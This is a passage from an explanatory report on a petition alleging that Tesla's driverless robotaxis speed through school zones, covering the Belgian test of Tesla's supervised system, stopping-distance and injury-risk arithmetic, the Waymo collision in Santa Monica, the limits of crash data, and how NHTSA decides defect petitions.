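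The group deliberately chose places where the limit drops, so the 55% figure is not an estimate for all 30 km/h roads. The sample of 29 stretches is also small. Even if they had been chosen at random, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 38% to 72%. The car sped less on ten stretches elsewhere in Belgium, although its screen made the same kind of error. It went too fast on 5 of 12 streets where children may play in the road and the limit is 20 km/h (12 mph), at an average of 26 km/h (16 mph).

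The group campaigns on road safety and wanted regulators to reconsider their approval of the system. It sent its report to the Dutch and Flemish authorities on 7 September and published the results, with sample videos, on 24 September in johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026). It also said the system was generally cautious and courteous towards pedestrians and cyclists.

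Tesla did not respond to questions about the Belgian test, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). In a study released earlier that month, the company said that cars using the system match surrounding traffic and do not speed excessively. A car can match traffic and still have the wrong speed limit, so the study doesn't answer the Belgian finding. The Dutch regulator said it would consider the report. A spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry called the product "a learning system" and said the driver "remains 100% responsible".

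Tesla's own European tests gave a far better result. Between June and November 2025, its test cars passed 649 of 652 school-zone tests (99.5%) on fixed routes in six cities, which did not include Brussels. But a car passed unless its safety driver took over, which drivers were told to do when necessary for safety or to prevent a traffic violation. If a driver let the car go a little too fast, it still passed. The cars drove the six routes 611 times in total, so the 652 tests probably took place in a small number of school zones, each visited repeatedly.

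### What carries over to the driverless cars

Whether the Belgian result applies to Texas depends on its cause. The problem may not exist in Austin if the software is misreading the European zone sign, because school-zone signs there look different. But if the software lets an ordinary limit from the map override the sign its cameras detect, the same error could happen at any school sign in Texas.

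The difficulty with time-restricted limits in Queensland seems more likely to carry over, because a car in a Texas school zone must also work out whether the limit applies. Flashing beacons make that easier in Austin than posted hours would. Tesla can also map and test its small service area there more thoroughly than all the roads its customers use.

Matching the speed of traffic is a general feature of the supervised product, and the June 2025 video of a robotaxi doing 39 mph is consistent with it. But Tesla could have switched the feature off for the Robotaxi since then, and it has a good reason to do so. Its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* support page tells owners that they are responsible for the car's speed at all times, and this usual answer to complaints about speed does not work when the car has no driver.

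The Belgian car may also have run different software from the cars in the petition's videos. It used a July 2026 setup for European customers, and the version in the videos is not public. The tests make the petition's allegation more plausible, but they don't confirm any of its incidents.

The supervised product's good safety record applies less well to the robotaxis than its faults do. Tesla reports 40% fewer major collisions on local roads in North America with the system on than in Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features. The company attributes the system's safety partly to drivers who stay attentive and can take over. Drivers may therefore have helped supervised cars avoid crashes, whereas the software alone is responsible when a car uses the wrong speed limit near a school.

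## What speed changes when a child steps into the road

A robotaxi that treats an active 20 mph school zone as an ordinary street may be doing 30 or 35 mph when a child runs into the road. At that speed the car needs more room to stop, and if it can't stop in time, it hits the child harder.

### Stopping distance

A car travels some distance before its brakes take effect and some more while they slow it down:

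stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ 2a

Here v is the speed in meters per second, t is the reaction time in seconds, and a is the braking rate in m/s². Doubling the speed doubles the distance the car travels during the reaction time and quadruples the distance it travels while braking.

Suppose a child appears 12 meters ahead, and the car reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s². From 20 mph (8.9 m/s), it travels 4.5 meters before braking and 5.7 meters while braking. It stops after about 10 meters, just short of the child. From 30 mph (13.4 m/s), it uses up 6.7 meters before braking, which leaves only 5.3. Its speed when it reaches the child is:

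√(13.4² − 2 × 7 × 5.3) ≈ 10.3 m/s, or about 23 mph

Driving 10 mph faster therefore turns a near miss into a 23 mph collision. Under steady braking, a car loses the same amount of speed every second, but it travels farthest in the first moments, so it loses little speed over the first few meters. The faster car is still doing nearly 26 mph where the slower one stops. A car that failed to recognize the school zone and was doing 35 mph would hit the child at just over 30 mph.

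All three inputs are assumptions. Braking at 7 m/s² is hard braking on a dry road, and half a second is a guess for an automated system, not a measurement of Tesla's. The calculation also assumes that the child stays in the car's path and that the car doesn't swerve. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Assumption | Result from 20 mph | Result from 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| As above | stops in time | hits at 23 mph |
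| Reaction takes 1 second | hits at 14 mph | hits at 30 mph |
| Braking at 5 m/s², as on a wet road | hits at 5 mph | hits at 25 mph |
| Child appears 8 meters ahead | hits at 12 mph | hits at 28 mph |
| Child appears 20 meters ahead | stops in time | stops with half a meter to spare |

The distance is the hardest input to estimate, because it depends on what was hiding the child. With the original numbers, the car can stop in time from at most about 22 mph. At 23 mph, a small violation in a 20 mph zone, it would hit the child at about 7 mph.

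### How the risk of death and injury rises

*The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality during a vehicle-pedestrian crash* (Hussain et al., 2019) pooled 20 studies and estimated a pedestrian's risk of death at about 5% for an impact at 19 mph, 10% at 23 mph and 50% at 37 mph. Each additional km/h raised the odds of death by about 11% (95% confidence interval 10% to 12%).

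Tefft (2013), in *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death*, studied 422 pedestrians hit in the United States between 1994 and 1998 and found a similar risk of death, 10% at 24 mph. The risk of severe injury reached 10% at a lower speed, 17 mph, and rose to 25% at 25 mph and 50% at 33 mph.

On these figures, the 23 mph impact in the example carries about a one in ten risk of death and a one in five risk of severe injury. For the car that was doing 35 mph, the risk of death is about one in four or five.

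These curves are less exact than they look. Investigators usually estimate the impact speed after the crash, and mild collisions are less likely to enter a database, so the recorded ones are deadlier on average than collisions overall. The crashes Tefft studied are also about 30 years old, and cars and emergency care have changed since then.

There is less evidence on children. *Pedestrian fatality risk as a function of car impact speed* (Rosén and Sander, 2009) used 490 German cases but included nobody under 15. A child is shorter than an adult, so the front of an SUV such as the Model Y may hit the chest or head instead of the legs. But averages across all ages include elderly people, who die at much lower impact speeds. Tefft found that a 70-year-old faced about the same risk of death as a 30-year-old hit almost 12 mph faster. The 10% figure could therefore be too high or too low for a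 nine-year-old, but the risk almost certainly climbs steeply with speed.

### Whether lower limits work, and how many people obey them

Slower traffic seems to mean fewer injuries. *Effect of 20 mph traffic speed zones on road injuries in London* (Grundy et al., 2009) found that the zones cut casualties by about 42%, after allowing for the general downward trend, with the largest reduction among younger children. But London's zones applied all day and slowed traffic with physical measures such as speed humps. A sign that flashes for an hour or two may achieve much less.

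Many drivers ignore school-zone signs. In a US survey from around 2000, the National SAFE KIDS Campaign found that about two-thirds of drivers exceeded the limit in the half hour before and after school. That figure is old, and compliance varies a lot with the street and the enforcement. A 2025 study of 250 Toronto school zones found that speed cameras cut the share of drivers who were speeding by 45%, so the cameras prevented a lot of speeding that signs alone had not.

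A robotaxi that always kept to 20 mph would be slower than many of the human drivers it replaced. Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor, defended Waymo in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* by saying that its cars follow the speed limit, unlike many humans in a school zone, and that a faster car would have caused a much worse collision. Tesla can't use the same defense if its robotaxis speed in school zones, as the petition alleges.

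### The Santa Monica collision

Riggs was talking about a crash on 23 January 2026, when a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The most detailed public account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body that investigates crashes and recommends safety improvements. The NTSB published these preliminary findings on 3 March and may still revise them.

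At about 8:30 a.m., during drop-off time, the Waymo let out a passenger at a stop sign in front of the school. It then turned left, empty, and drove north on 24th Street at 17 mph. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth car, walked to its front and crossed quickly between it and a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo braked but hit the girl near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the curb. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

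The Waymo stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote assistance worker in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, where it stayed until police arrived. Police said the girl had crossed outside an available crosswalk and away from an on-duty crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

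NHTSA (2026) earlier reported that the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB, which drew on video from the school and the car, describes the SUV as one of the queuing vehicles. In both accounts, large vehicles blocked the view on a street where parents were dropping off children.

The collision happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of another with a 15 mph limit. If the car had already left the slower zone when the girl appeared, it was going 8 mph under the limit. College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School*, a blogger's account of a visit to the site, reports that the 15 mph limit applies when children are present and concludes that the car was speeding. The blogger wrote it before the NTSB published the collision's location.

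Newton (2026), in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, argues more carefully that the car was probably above 15 mph moments earlier, while still in the slower zone. That is possible but not established. With the same braking and reaction time as in the example above, the car would have been about 7 meters from the point of impact when the girl appeared, and so about 5 meters past the end of the 15 mph zone. It could have sped up from 15 to 17 mph over that distance with ordinary acceleration. The car's log would show whether it was speeding in the slower zone, but the NTSB has not published its speed there.

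### What NHTSA wants to know

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE26001, five days after the crash. It covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles and began with one crash report, which Waymo had to file under NHTSA's Standing General Order on crashes involving automated driving.

NHTSA is investigating whether the Waymo car "exercised appropriate caution" given the nearby school, the time of day and the children present, not only whether it braked quickly. The agency also planned to examine how Waymo's software is meant to behave in and near school zones, including whether it keeps to posted speed limits, and what the car did after the impact.

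NHTSA then sent Waymo detailed questions, which appear in the public copy of Waymo's reply, though the answers do not. NHTSA asked:

- how Waymo identifies and maps school zones, and whether its approach varies by place
- how it determines the speed limit that applies in one
- how many times each car has driven through a school zone or stopped in one for a passenger
- how the software detects children and groups of children

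It also asked for video from 30 seconds before the impact, along with the car's speed, planned path and predictions of where other people would go. The same information about Tesla's cars would answer much of what the petition leaves open.

As far as public sources show, neither agency had announced a conclusion by early December 2026, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentioned the January investigation on 9 November without reporting an outcome. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving safety, expected the board's separate investigation of Waymo and school buses to take 12 to 24 months. A similar pace here would put the final report between early 2027 and early 2028.

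### Would a human have done better?

Waymo presented the crash as evidence that its technology works. The company wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, while a fully attentive human would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The NTSB also gives 17 mph as the car's speed before braking but has published no impact speed, so the figure of under 6 mph comes from Waymo alone.

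The 14 mph figure comes from a computer model, probably the one Waymo calls NIEON. Victor (2021), a set of Waymo slides, describes NIEON's imaginary driver as unimpaired and "attentive with eyes always on the conflict". That is a demanding standard, because real drivers look at their phones or at the car behind. One who did so at 17 mph could easily have hit the girl without braking at all.

If both brake at 7 m/s², the human driver in Waymo's comparison hits the child at 14 mph instead of 6 mph because they start braking about 0.3 seconds later than the car. A computer could plausibly react that much sooner, and the slower impact is much less dangerous.

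But the comparison starts both drivers at 17 mph. Koopman's main objection in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* is that the model leaves out whether the car should have been more cautious before the child came into view. Koopman argues that a child appearing between stopped cars at drop-off time is not unusual, and that a careful driver would already have slowed down. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports that Koopman also suggested such a driver might have taken another route. It also quotes Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, who wants Waymo to release the video so people can see what the girl was doing before she emerged.

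Waymo's own numbers allow a rough test of this objection. Braking equally hard over the same distance takes the same amount off the *square* of a car's speed. The fastest speed from which the Waymo could have stopped just before reaching the girl is therefore about:

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph

The true threshold is slightly higher, because a slower car also covers less ground while it reacts. So at 15 mph, the limit that had applied 40 feet earlier, the car would probably have stopped in time. The girl came from the car's left and was near its right headlight when it hit her, so she had almost crossed its path. A slower car would also have given her more time to get clear.

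By the same arithmetic, an attentive human driver, reacting 0.3 seconds later, would have needed to approach at about 13 mph to avoid hitting her. Slowing down by 4 mph beforehand would have made up for the computer's faster reaction. These results assume that the girl appeared at the same distance in each case, and any rounding in Waymo's figures would affect them, but they suggest that Koopman's objection is substantive.

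It is unclear how many human drivers would have been going 13 mph. The College Towns blogger thought cars should only creep through the area at those hours, but surveys of school zones suggest that many drivers go too fast. Koopman's description of a robot that "obliviously drives at the posted speed limit" doesn't quite fit this crash, since the Waymo was well below the limit where it hit the girl. It may have slowed for the conditions, or it may have been picking up speed after the turn.

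Waymo's claim is therefore plausible when its car is compared with an attentive human driving at the same speed, and probably also with a typical driver. It doesn't hold when the comparison is with a driver who had already slowed to 13 mph, which is closer to NHTSA's question about appropriate caution.

In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a model that could address it, ReD (Reference Driver), developed with researchers at TU Delft in the Netherlands. The older model focuses on when a human would react to a threat, while ReD can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. There appears to be no public rerun of the Santa Monica crash with ReD. A rerun would be a fairer test, although its result would still depend on how much caution the model's designers expect of a competent driver near a school.

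Tesla's robotaxis need to obey the school-zone limit, but that may not be enough. A car doing 30 mph in a 20 mph zone loses most of its chance to stop for a child 12 meters away. But if the child appears from between parked cars only 8 meters away, even a car doing 20 mph hits them at about 12 mph. To stop in time, it would have to be doing about 17 mph, which is below the posted limit.

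## What the evidence can show about how often the robotaxis speed

The petitioner's three videos can show, at most, that robotaxis broke a school-zone limit on the occasions someone filmed. Working out how often this happens would also require knowing how many times the cars passed a school within the limit, which nobody outside Tesla knows.

### What a video can prove

A video proves a violation if it shows the car's speed, the posted limit and that the limit was in effect at the time. A passenger can film the speed on the car's screen. If the video was filmed from the sidewalk, a viewer can time the car between two landmarks. A car covers 20 meters in 2.2 seconds at 20 mph and in 1.5 seconds at 30 mph. Misjudging the distance by a meter changes the calculated speed by about 5%, or 1 mph at 20 mph, so a viewer with a good clip can tell 30 mph from 20 but not 21 from 20.

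The best proof that a school zone was active is a flashing beacon in the same shot. If the sign lists hours instead, the viewer needs to know the time of filming, but a social media post usually shows only the upload time.

The petition blames the automated driving system, but a video may not show whether that system was in control. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts five crashes in which a remote operator was driving the robotaxi but Tesla told NHTSA that the automated system was engaged. In the three that Electrek describes, the operator had stepped in to help a stopped car and then hit something at 9 mph or less. A remote operator is therefore unlikely to have been driving a robotaxi that passed a school at 30 mph, but only Tesla's records could rule this out.

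Even three perfect videos would not show how often the robotaxis speed, because the videos don't show how many times the cars passed through active school zones. Three violations in 300 passes would be a rate of 1%, while three in 300,000 would be 0.001%. Few people would post a clip of a robotaxi passing a school at 20 mph, so posted clips make speeding look more common than it is. But most speeding probably goes unfilmed, which makes it look less common, and the videos can't show which effect is larger.

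NHTSA can suspect a wider problem without knowing a rate. When it opened its investigation of Waymo and school buses, it had a single incident and a fleet that had driven more than 100 million miles, and it reasoned that "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high." The same reasoning applies to Tesla, since cars with the same software will tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. But the inference is weaker for Tesla, because its driverless cars had driven only about 2 million miles by the end of September 2026, according to Motorhead. Waymo's fleet was driving that far every week when NHTSA opened its investigation.

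The locations of the three videos also matter. In its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, NHTSA noted that several cars had run red lights at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested a repeatable fault. If all three videos came from one school zone, they would likewise suggest a problem with the sign or map there, while videos from three different zones would suggest a more general problem.

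### What the public records leave out

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes, not traffic violations. Under the current version, in force since June 2025, companies must report the most severe crashes within five days and lesser ones monthly. A company with no crashes in a month doesn't have to report anything, according to NHTSA's notice in the Federal Register. The data therefore doesn't include a robotaxi that drives 35 mph through an active 20 mph school zone without hitting anything.

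Tesla had reported 17 robotaxi crashes by May 2026 (Electrek, *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*) and 22 by July (Electrek, *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*, 2026). Motorhead counted 43 by late November. Of those 43, 24 involved driverless cars and 19 involved cars with safety monitors. Four of the eight reported Cybercab crashes involved cars under human supervision (Loynds, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, 2026).

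These crash reports contain little evidence about speeding. In 14 of the first 17 crashes, the robotaxi was traveling at 9 mph or less, including six in which it was stopped. In several crashes, another driver hit it from behind. None of the 17 narratives mentions a school.

Even a narrative that gives the car's speed may not give the speed limit. In September 2026 a robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 mph, and a passenger later reported seeking medical care. The summary in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* omits the posted limit, so a reader can't tell whether 29 mph was too fast. The reports can also contain errors. Electrek noticed that in one report from June 2026, Tesla's narrative described the car as coming to a stop, while another field listed it as backing up.

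The City of Austin's own log, which can include incidents without a crash, listed 10 incidents or complaints about Tesla's automated cars between June 2025 and early September 2026, according to Axios' *Feds probe Tesla's Cybercabs; Texas takes back seat*. The city classed seven as safety concerns, including a car that failed to yield at a crosswalk, one that ran a flashing red light and one that went the wrong way down a temporary one-way street. On 2 September a pedestrian reported a near miss with an empty robotaxi on South Congress Avenue.

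None of the examples Axios gives is about speeding, but that is weak evidence that the cars don't speed. A problem enters the log only if someone notices it and knows where to report it. A person on the sidewalk will notice a car going the wrong way, but may not notice one doing 28 mph in a 20 mph zone. The log also covers only one of the cities where Tesla runs the service.

Until May 2026, Tesla was the only operator of automated cars that withheld every crash narrative as confidential, arguing that disclosure would cause it financial harm. It then released all 17, and Electrek concluded that most of the crashes were not the software's fault, so the secrecy had probably made Tesla's record look worse than it was. Tesla's answers to NHTSA's 2025 questions remain confidential, and federal records of crashes involving its driver assistance still had redactions in November, according to Hill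 and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

### Tesla's claim of "zero notable incidents"

Tesla made its best public case for its driverless cars on the earnings call for the second quarter of 2026. Ashok Elluswamy, its vice president of AI, told investors that robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles in six cities with "zero notable incidents". Potter's *Tesla Robotaxi Pushes Through Austin Bollards* contrasts this claim with the 22 incident reports Tesla had filed with regulators by then.

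The two figures contradict each other less than they seem to. At least 17 of the 22 crashes happened with a safety monitor in the car, so they don't belong to the 380,000 unsupervised miles, and dividing those miles by 22 crashes would give a meaningless rate. Cars with monitors had driven an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January, according to Fortune (2026).

It is also unclear what Elluswamy meant by "notable". He could reasonably leave out a car that another driver hit at a red light. A few weeks after the call, a passenger filmed a driverless Model Y in Austin stopping at a row of flexible posts, then creeping forward and pushing through them. Nobody was hurt, and Tesla might not call that notable either, although the car drove into a space clearly closed to traffic.

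By the end of September, the driverless cars had crashed 24 times in nearly 2 million miles, or about once every 80,000 miles. Motorhead argues that crashes have risen faster than mileage. But combining its numbers with Elluswamy's figure gives the driverless cars roughly one crash per 40,000 to 60,000 miles before the call and one per 90,000 or more afterward, so their crashes may have risen more slowly than their mileage. The counts are small, and the two mileage figures may not use the same definition.

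None of these numbers measures speeding. A car could exceed the limit at every school for 380,000 miles without hitting anything, or be rear-ended while obeying every limit. Most of the miles are also irrelevant to school zones, because the cars drove them at night, on weekends, during school holidays or on streets without a school.

### The data that would give a rate

To work out how often the robotaxis speed, NHTSA would need a record of every pass through an active school zone, including the uneventful ones.

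| Data for each pass | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Speed and position, several times a second | shows how far over the limit the car went, for how long, and whether it slowed before the sign or after it |
| Posted limit and beacon state, from the city | shows what the car should have done |
| Limit the software was using, and the maximum speed it allowed | separates a missed school zone from a decision to exceed a known limit |
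| Software version | shows whether an update has already fixed the problem |
| Who was driving | separates the software from remote operators and safety monitors |

The posted limit and beacon state need to come from a source other than the car. If Tesla searched its logs only for cars that exceeded the limit their software was using, as it did in Europe, the search would not find a robotaxi that missed the beacon and drove at 35 mph. If Austin's remote beacon system keeps a history, it may be able to supply the state of each beacon at the time.

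Tesla probably has much of the rest, and it may also have video of some passes through school zones. According to Senator Markey's office, former employees who labeled footage from Teslas running Full Self-Driving described cars that nearly struck children. Those accounts concern a different product, but they show that Tesla staff have reviewed footage of the software's mistakes.

No federal rule requires companies to publish how often their cars obey speed limits. NHTSA plans a rule on assessing automated driving that would identify ways to predict and track safety, but the rule is at an early stage, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *View Rule*. NHTSA can, however, demand data in an investigation. It asked Waymo for a count of its school-zone trips, and the same count from Tesla would provide the total needed to calculate how often its robotaxis speed on those trips.

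### How many clean passes it would take

Suppose NHTSA got these records and found no speeding at all. The true rate could still be above zero, because a rare fault might not have shown up yet. If p is the chance of speeding on any one pass, and the passes are independent, the chance of n clean passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

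Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

With 30 clean passes, the rate could still be about 10%, and with 300 it could be 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean passes. Any violations in the records raise the number:

| Violations found | Passes needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
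| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 3 | about 7,800 |

A rate of 1 speeding violation per 1,000 passes through a school zone would be far lower than that of human drivers, but a large fleet would still produce regular violations. If 1,000 robotaxis each made two passes on a school day, there would be about two violations.

Tesla may already have enough passes. If a robotaxi goes through an active zone once every 100 miles, which is only a guess, 3,000 passes would take 300,000 miles of driving on school days. The driverless fleet had driven several times that distance by the end of September, although it probably drove many of those miles during the summer break.

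The assumption that passes are independent is a bigger problem. A robotaxi that handles one beacon correctly on Monday will probably handle it correctly on Tuesday, so 3,000 passes of the same beacon are weak evidence of how it will handle a sign across town. The number of different zones also matters. If the cars passed 60 randomly chosen zones many times each and never sped, they could still speed in up to about 5% of all zones. A software update can also change how the cars behave, so passes without speeding on an old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

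Showing that speeding is common takes far fewer passes than showing that it is rare. Volunteers could do it without Tesla's help by measuring robotaxis with a radar gun beside a flashing beacon, or by booking rides past schools and filming the screen. If 10 of 20 passes broke the limit, the true rate for those zones would probably be between 27% and 73%, and even 27% would be too high. Twenty passes without speeding would not show that speeding is rare, because the cars could still be speeding on one pass in seven.

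## How NHTSA decides a petition, and when breaking a traffic law is a defect

To decide the petition, NHTSA only has to determine whether the allegation deserves an investigation. It can do this without knowing how often the robotaxis speed, and an investigation could then collect that data.

### How the agency reviews a petition

Any "interested person" may petition NHTSA to consider ordering a recall (49 U.S.C. 30162), even if they don't own the car. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for petition*, a petition must be in English, have the word "Petition" in its heading, state the facts that the petitioner claims make an order necessary, briefly describe that order, and give the petitioner's name and address. NHTSA therefore probably knows who filed the robotaxi petition, although the public doesn't.

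The rule doesn't require a minimum number of incidents or any engineering evidence, so three video links can be enough for a valid petition, though persuading NHTSA to grant it is harder.

NHTSA's staff then carry out a technical review. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical review* provision, they may limit the review to the petition and information the agency already has, or they may collect more information or hold a public meeting. For example, NHTSA already has Tesla's confidential 2025 answers about the robotaxi service.

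NHTSA can also question the manufacturer at this stage. *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition* (Lee-Jones, 2026) reports that the agency requested information from Tesla while reviewing a petition about sudden acceleration. NHTSA can legally demand answers in any investigation it needs to enforce the vehicle safety law. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the letter to Tesla about traffic violations under Full Self-Driving, warns of penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, and up to about $139 million for a related series. A single violation would take almost 14 years to reach that maximum, so the daily fine is a weak threat to a company of Tesla's size unless NHTSA counts many violations at once.

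NHTSA has wide discretion over whether to grant a petition. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of agency action on the petition*, the agency considers the technical review and may also consider its resources, its priorities and its chances of winning a lawsuit over the resulting order, so it can turn down a plausible petition because it has more urgent work.

These factors seem fairly favorable to the robotaxi petition. An investigation would involve one company and perhaps 1,000 cars, and Tesla probably has the necessary logs. The allegation also concerns children and driverless cars, which NHTSA has treated as a priority in its investigation of the Santa Monica crash. The chances in court are less clear, because no court appears to have decided whether speeding by driverless software is a safety defect.

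NHTSA must publish its reasons for a denial, but the petitioner can't usually get a court to overturn the decision. In *Center for Auto Safety v. Dole* (1988), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that courts could not review NHTSA's denial of such a petition, partly because the agency's rule gave them no usable standard for judging how it set priorities.

### The deadline and NHTSA's record

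The law gives NHTSA 120 days to decide a petition, and in this case that period ends on 21 January 2027. Congress reworded the deadline in 2021 but kept it at 120 days, and that section of the law sets no penalty for missing it.

NHTSA missed the deadline on each of these four petitions about Tesla:

| Allegation | Start | Denial | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden acceleration from an unidentified defect | 19 December 2019 | January 2021 | about 13 months |
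| Sudden acceleration because the controls invite pedal errors | 21 March 2023 | March 2026 | about 3 years |
| Sudden acceleration from an electronics fault | June 2023, when the review began | 4 December 2026 | about 3½ years |
| Model 3 door releases that are hard to find | 7 November 2025 | 24 July 2026 | 259 days |

Even the fastest decision took more than twice as long as the law allows. At that pace, the robotaxi decision would come on 9 June 2027. NHTSA opened this file unusually quickly, so it may also decide faster. But a missed deadline would be normal and would not show whether the agency was likely to grant the petition.

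NHTSA denied all four petitions, but that is a small sample. If the four were a random selection of independent cases, the true grant rate could still be as high as 53%. They aren't independent, since three concern sudden acceleration and one of those was a request to reopen another. We found no figure for the share of all petitions that NHTSA grants.

NHTSA does grant some petitions. In October 2009 the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, petitioned about the fuel tanks of older Jeep Grand Cherokees, which could catch fire when another vehicle hit them from behind. NHTSA took much longer than 120 days to decide that petition too, and opened an investigation in August 2010. In June 2013 Chrysler agreed to recall about 1.6 million Jeeps.

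The number of complaints doesn't seem to determine the result. The 2019 petition about sudden acceleration cited 232 complaints and 203 crashes among 662,000 Teslas, according to Insurance Journal (2021). That was about 35 complaints per 100,000 cars, but NHTSA denied the petition because it concluded that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. The agency began investigating Full Self-Driving over traffic violations with only about 2 reports per 100,000 cars.

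The acceleration petitions failed on the question of cause. Lee-Jones reported that, in the December 2026 denial, NHTSA found "no basis to correlate the petitioner's hypothesis" with the incidents. Tesla can't blame a robotaxi passenger for pressing the wrong pedal, but it could blame a remote operator, a safety monitor or a faulty school sign, or show that the school zone in a video was not active.

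The door-release petition is a more worrying precedent for the robotaxi petitioner. According to Electrek's *NHTSA denies Tesla door-release defect petition, opens new door rules*, NHTSA found only one complaint that matched the allegation, and the petitioner had filed it. The robotaxi file may also rest on one person's submission. But the door petition covered 179,031 cars, whose owners had far more chances to complain than the passengers of a small robotaxi fleet.

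In the same decision, NHTSA agreed to start writing door-safety rules for the whole industry. It could similarly deny the robotaxi petition and address school zones in its planned rules on automated driving. That would help with future cars, but it would leave Tesla to fix any fault in the current software without a recall.

### What follows a denial or a grant

When NHTSA denies a petition, it closes the file and declines an investigation that might lead to a recall. A denial doesn't establish that the cars are safe. NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021), for example, found insufficient evidence for further action "at this time". News reports often misleadingly call a denial a rejected recall, as Claims Journal's *Recall of 2.2 Million Tesla Vehicles Over Acceleration Claims Rejected* (2026) does.

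NHTSA could reexamine robotaxi speeding in school zones without a new petition. Complaints, crash reports and media reports prompted its Full Self-Driving investigation. A robotaxi crash near a school or radar measurements of the cars' speeds could likewise prompt an investigation.

If NHTSA grants the petition, the Office of Defects Investigation must promptly start an investigation, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart A—General*. The usual path is:

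1. In a preliminary evaluation, investigators ask the manufacturer for data and look for a pattern.
2. If the concern survives, they begin an engineering analysis, a more detailed study that may include their own tests.
3. If they find a safety defect, they can ask the manufacturer for a recall.
4. If the manufacturer refuses, NHTSA can make an initial decision, hear the company's response and order a recall, which the company can fight in court.

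Most manufacturers agree to a recall long before the last step, and they can do so at any point.

The process can be slow, as in another Tesla investigation. In 2024 NHTSA began examining whether Full Self-Driving can handle glare, fog and other conditions that impair its cameras. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026, covering about 3.2 million cars, according to CarPro's *Feds Upgrade Probe Of Tesla Self-Driving System* (2026). By then it had identified nine incidents, up from four at first, CBT News reported. E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode* lists one death and two injuries among them.

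An investigation can also end without a recall. In July 2026 NHTSA closed a 2022 preliminary evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Granting the petition would therefore be a reason to expect more evidence about the robotaxis, but a much weaker reason to expect a recall.

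### What makes a fault a safety defect

The vehicle safety law requires a recall when a vehicle has a defect "related to motor vehicle safety". The defect can be in the vehicle's performance as well as its parts, and it must create an unreasonable risk of crashes, or of death or injury in a crash.

The leading case on the first part is *United States v. General Motors* (1975), about truck wheels that broke. The appeals court in Washington held that a vehicle has a defect if it is subject to a significant number of failures in normal operation. The number can be small, as long as it is more than trivial. Whether it is significant depends on the failure rate, the rate for comparable parts, and how important the part is to safety. The government doesn't have to identify the engineering cause.

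A robotaxi's normal operation includes driving through school zones when the school-zone speed limit is active. If 1,000 cars each made two such passes per school day and sped on 1% of them, they would break the limit about 20 times a day, or 3,600 times in a 180-day school year. A court could easily call that more than trivial for something as important as speed. Three incidents over the life of the service would be harder to judge.

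Two 1977 cases, also against General Motors, deal with risk. In one, about carburetors that could cause engine fires, the court held that the government does not have to wait for injuries when a defect is that dangerous and some failures are certain. In the other, a steering part broke mostly during slow turns, such as when parking. The company pointed to the small number of injuries, but the court still considered a sudden loss of steering an unreasonable risk.

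The government can lose these cases too. In the 1980s it tried to force a recall of General Motors' X-cars, a family of compact cars, because their rear wheels allegedly locked too early under braking and made them skid. The government had many complaints from owners, but any car can skid, and in 1988 the appeals court agreed that it had not shown that a defect made these cars skid.

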